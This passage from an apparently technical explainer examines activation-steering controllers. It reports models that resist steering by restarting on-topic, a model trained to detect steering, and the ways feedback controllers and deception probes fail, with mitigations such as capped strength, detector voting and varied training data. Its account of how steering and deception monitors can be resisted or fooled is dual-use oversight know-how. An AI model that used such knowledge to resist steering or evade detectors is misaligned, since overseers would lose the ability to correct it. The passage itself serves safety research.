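Stronger steering may also prevent the model from recovering. Successful restarts were most common just below the strength at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. At higher strengths, the output became repetitive and recovery was rarer. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting, successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Adding that instruction after tuning a controller would therefore change the system the controller was tuned for.

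They also found 26 internal features that were 4.4 times more active during off-topic text in responses with restarts than in responses without them. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts by 25%. A controller might be able to use their activity as a sign of resistance and reduce the steering strength, though the set is mixed and some features may respond to other things.

We shouldn't expect every model to resist steering, because the explicit restarts were rare and McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering towards honesty or away from harm. A model can also detect steering without resisting it. In *Steering Awareness*, Gemma 2 9B gave the wrong answer it was steered towards in 14% of trials before it was trained to detect steering and in 40% afterwards. Part of the increase arose because the trained models stayed coherent under strong steering that garbled the original models'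 output.

### More places to fail than a fixed vector

| Problem | Fixed vector | Controller that reads activations |
|---|---|---|
| The direction doesn't affect the behaviour | Fails | Fails, and may push harder |
| Inputs need different strengths | Pushes some too far or too little | Adjusts, if the readings are right |
| Another feature changes the reading | Same push | Wrong push |
| New inputs shift the readings | Same push, perhaps with less effect | Wrong push, perhaps with less effect |
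| Steering distorts the readings | Same push | Later pushes are wrong |
| The gains are too high | No feedback gains | May oscillate |
| The model resists | Loses some of its effect | May push harder or register nothing |

The controller improves on a fixed vector in one row of the table, the one for differences between inputs, and takes on new risks in most of the others. That improvement can still be enough to justify using it, because inputs often differ and a detector may be accurate on nearly all the traffic a service receives. But the detector's failures will cluster on kinds of input not used for calibration, where testing is also least likely to find them.

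Limiting how hard a controller can push removes some of the risk. If it can push only between zero and the strength of a well-tested fixed vector, a bad reading can't reverse the steering or make it stronger than the fixed version, though it can still switch the steering off. In the politeness example, the legal notice would stay at 1 instead of falling to −0.4.

Another option is to use several detectors. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single improved deception detector raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best detector for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose those detectors after seeing the results, so getting the larger gain in practice requires knowing which type of deception to expect. A majority vote avoids that choice. If three detectors each make errors on 10% of inputs, independently, the majority is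 wrong on 2.8%. Voting wouldn't help if the detectors shared the same error, however, as three trained on the same polite letters would if they all mistook formality for politeness.

Training the detector on more varied data addresses the cause of the mismatch. In Kumar's tests, the largest model's detector fell to chance when the style of the text changed, for example to slang or sarcasm. Detectors trained on four styles averaged about 0.98 on four others. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reduces activations to a few directions taken from harmful and harmless personas before training the detector, which improved generalisation across ten datasets.

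A controller can also abstain when its measurement may be unreliable. DSAS does this in a simple way by skipping any layer whose detector had low accuracy in training. For unfamiliar inputs, the designer has to choose between no steering and moderate steering at a fixed strength. No steering is safer for an assistant that rarely needs correction, while fixed steering may be safer where a missed harmful answer is worse than an unnecessary refusal. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tried a gate for steering towards "unknown" on factual questions. The gate protected correct answers, but it passed the paper's own test in only one model, Qwen.

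The most direct remedy is to check the text. A classifier could score each paragraph and raise the setpoint if the projection is on target but the text isn't polite. For the business letter, a setpoint of 8.75 would bring politeness to 4. This adds a slow loop around the fast one, because the classifier can act only after the model has written something. Text classifiers also make mistakes, and some behaviours can't be detected from the answer alone. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets, the honest and deceptive answers are word-for-word identical, and one is a lie only because of the situation described in the system prompt.
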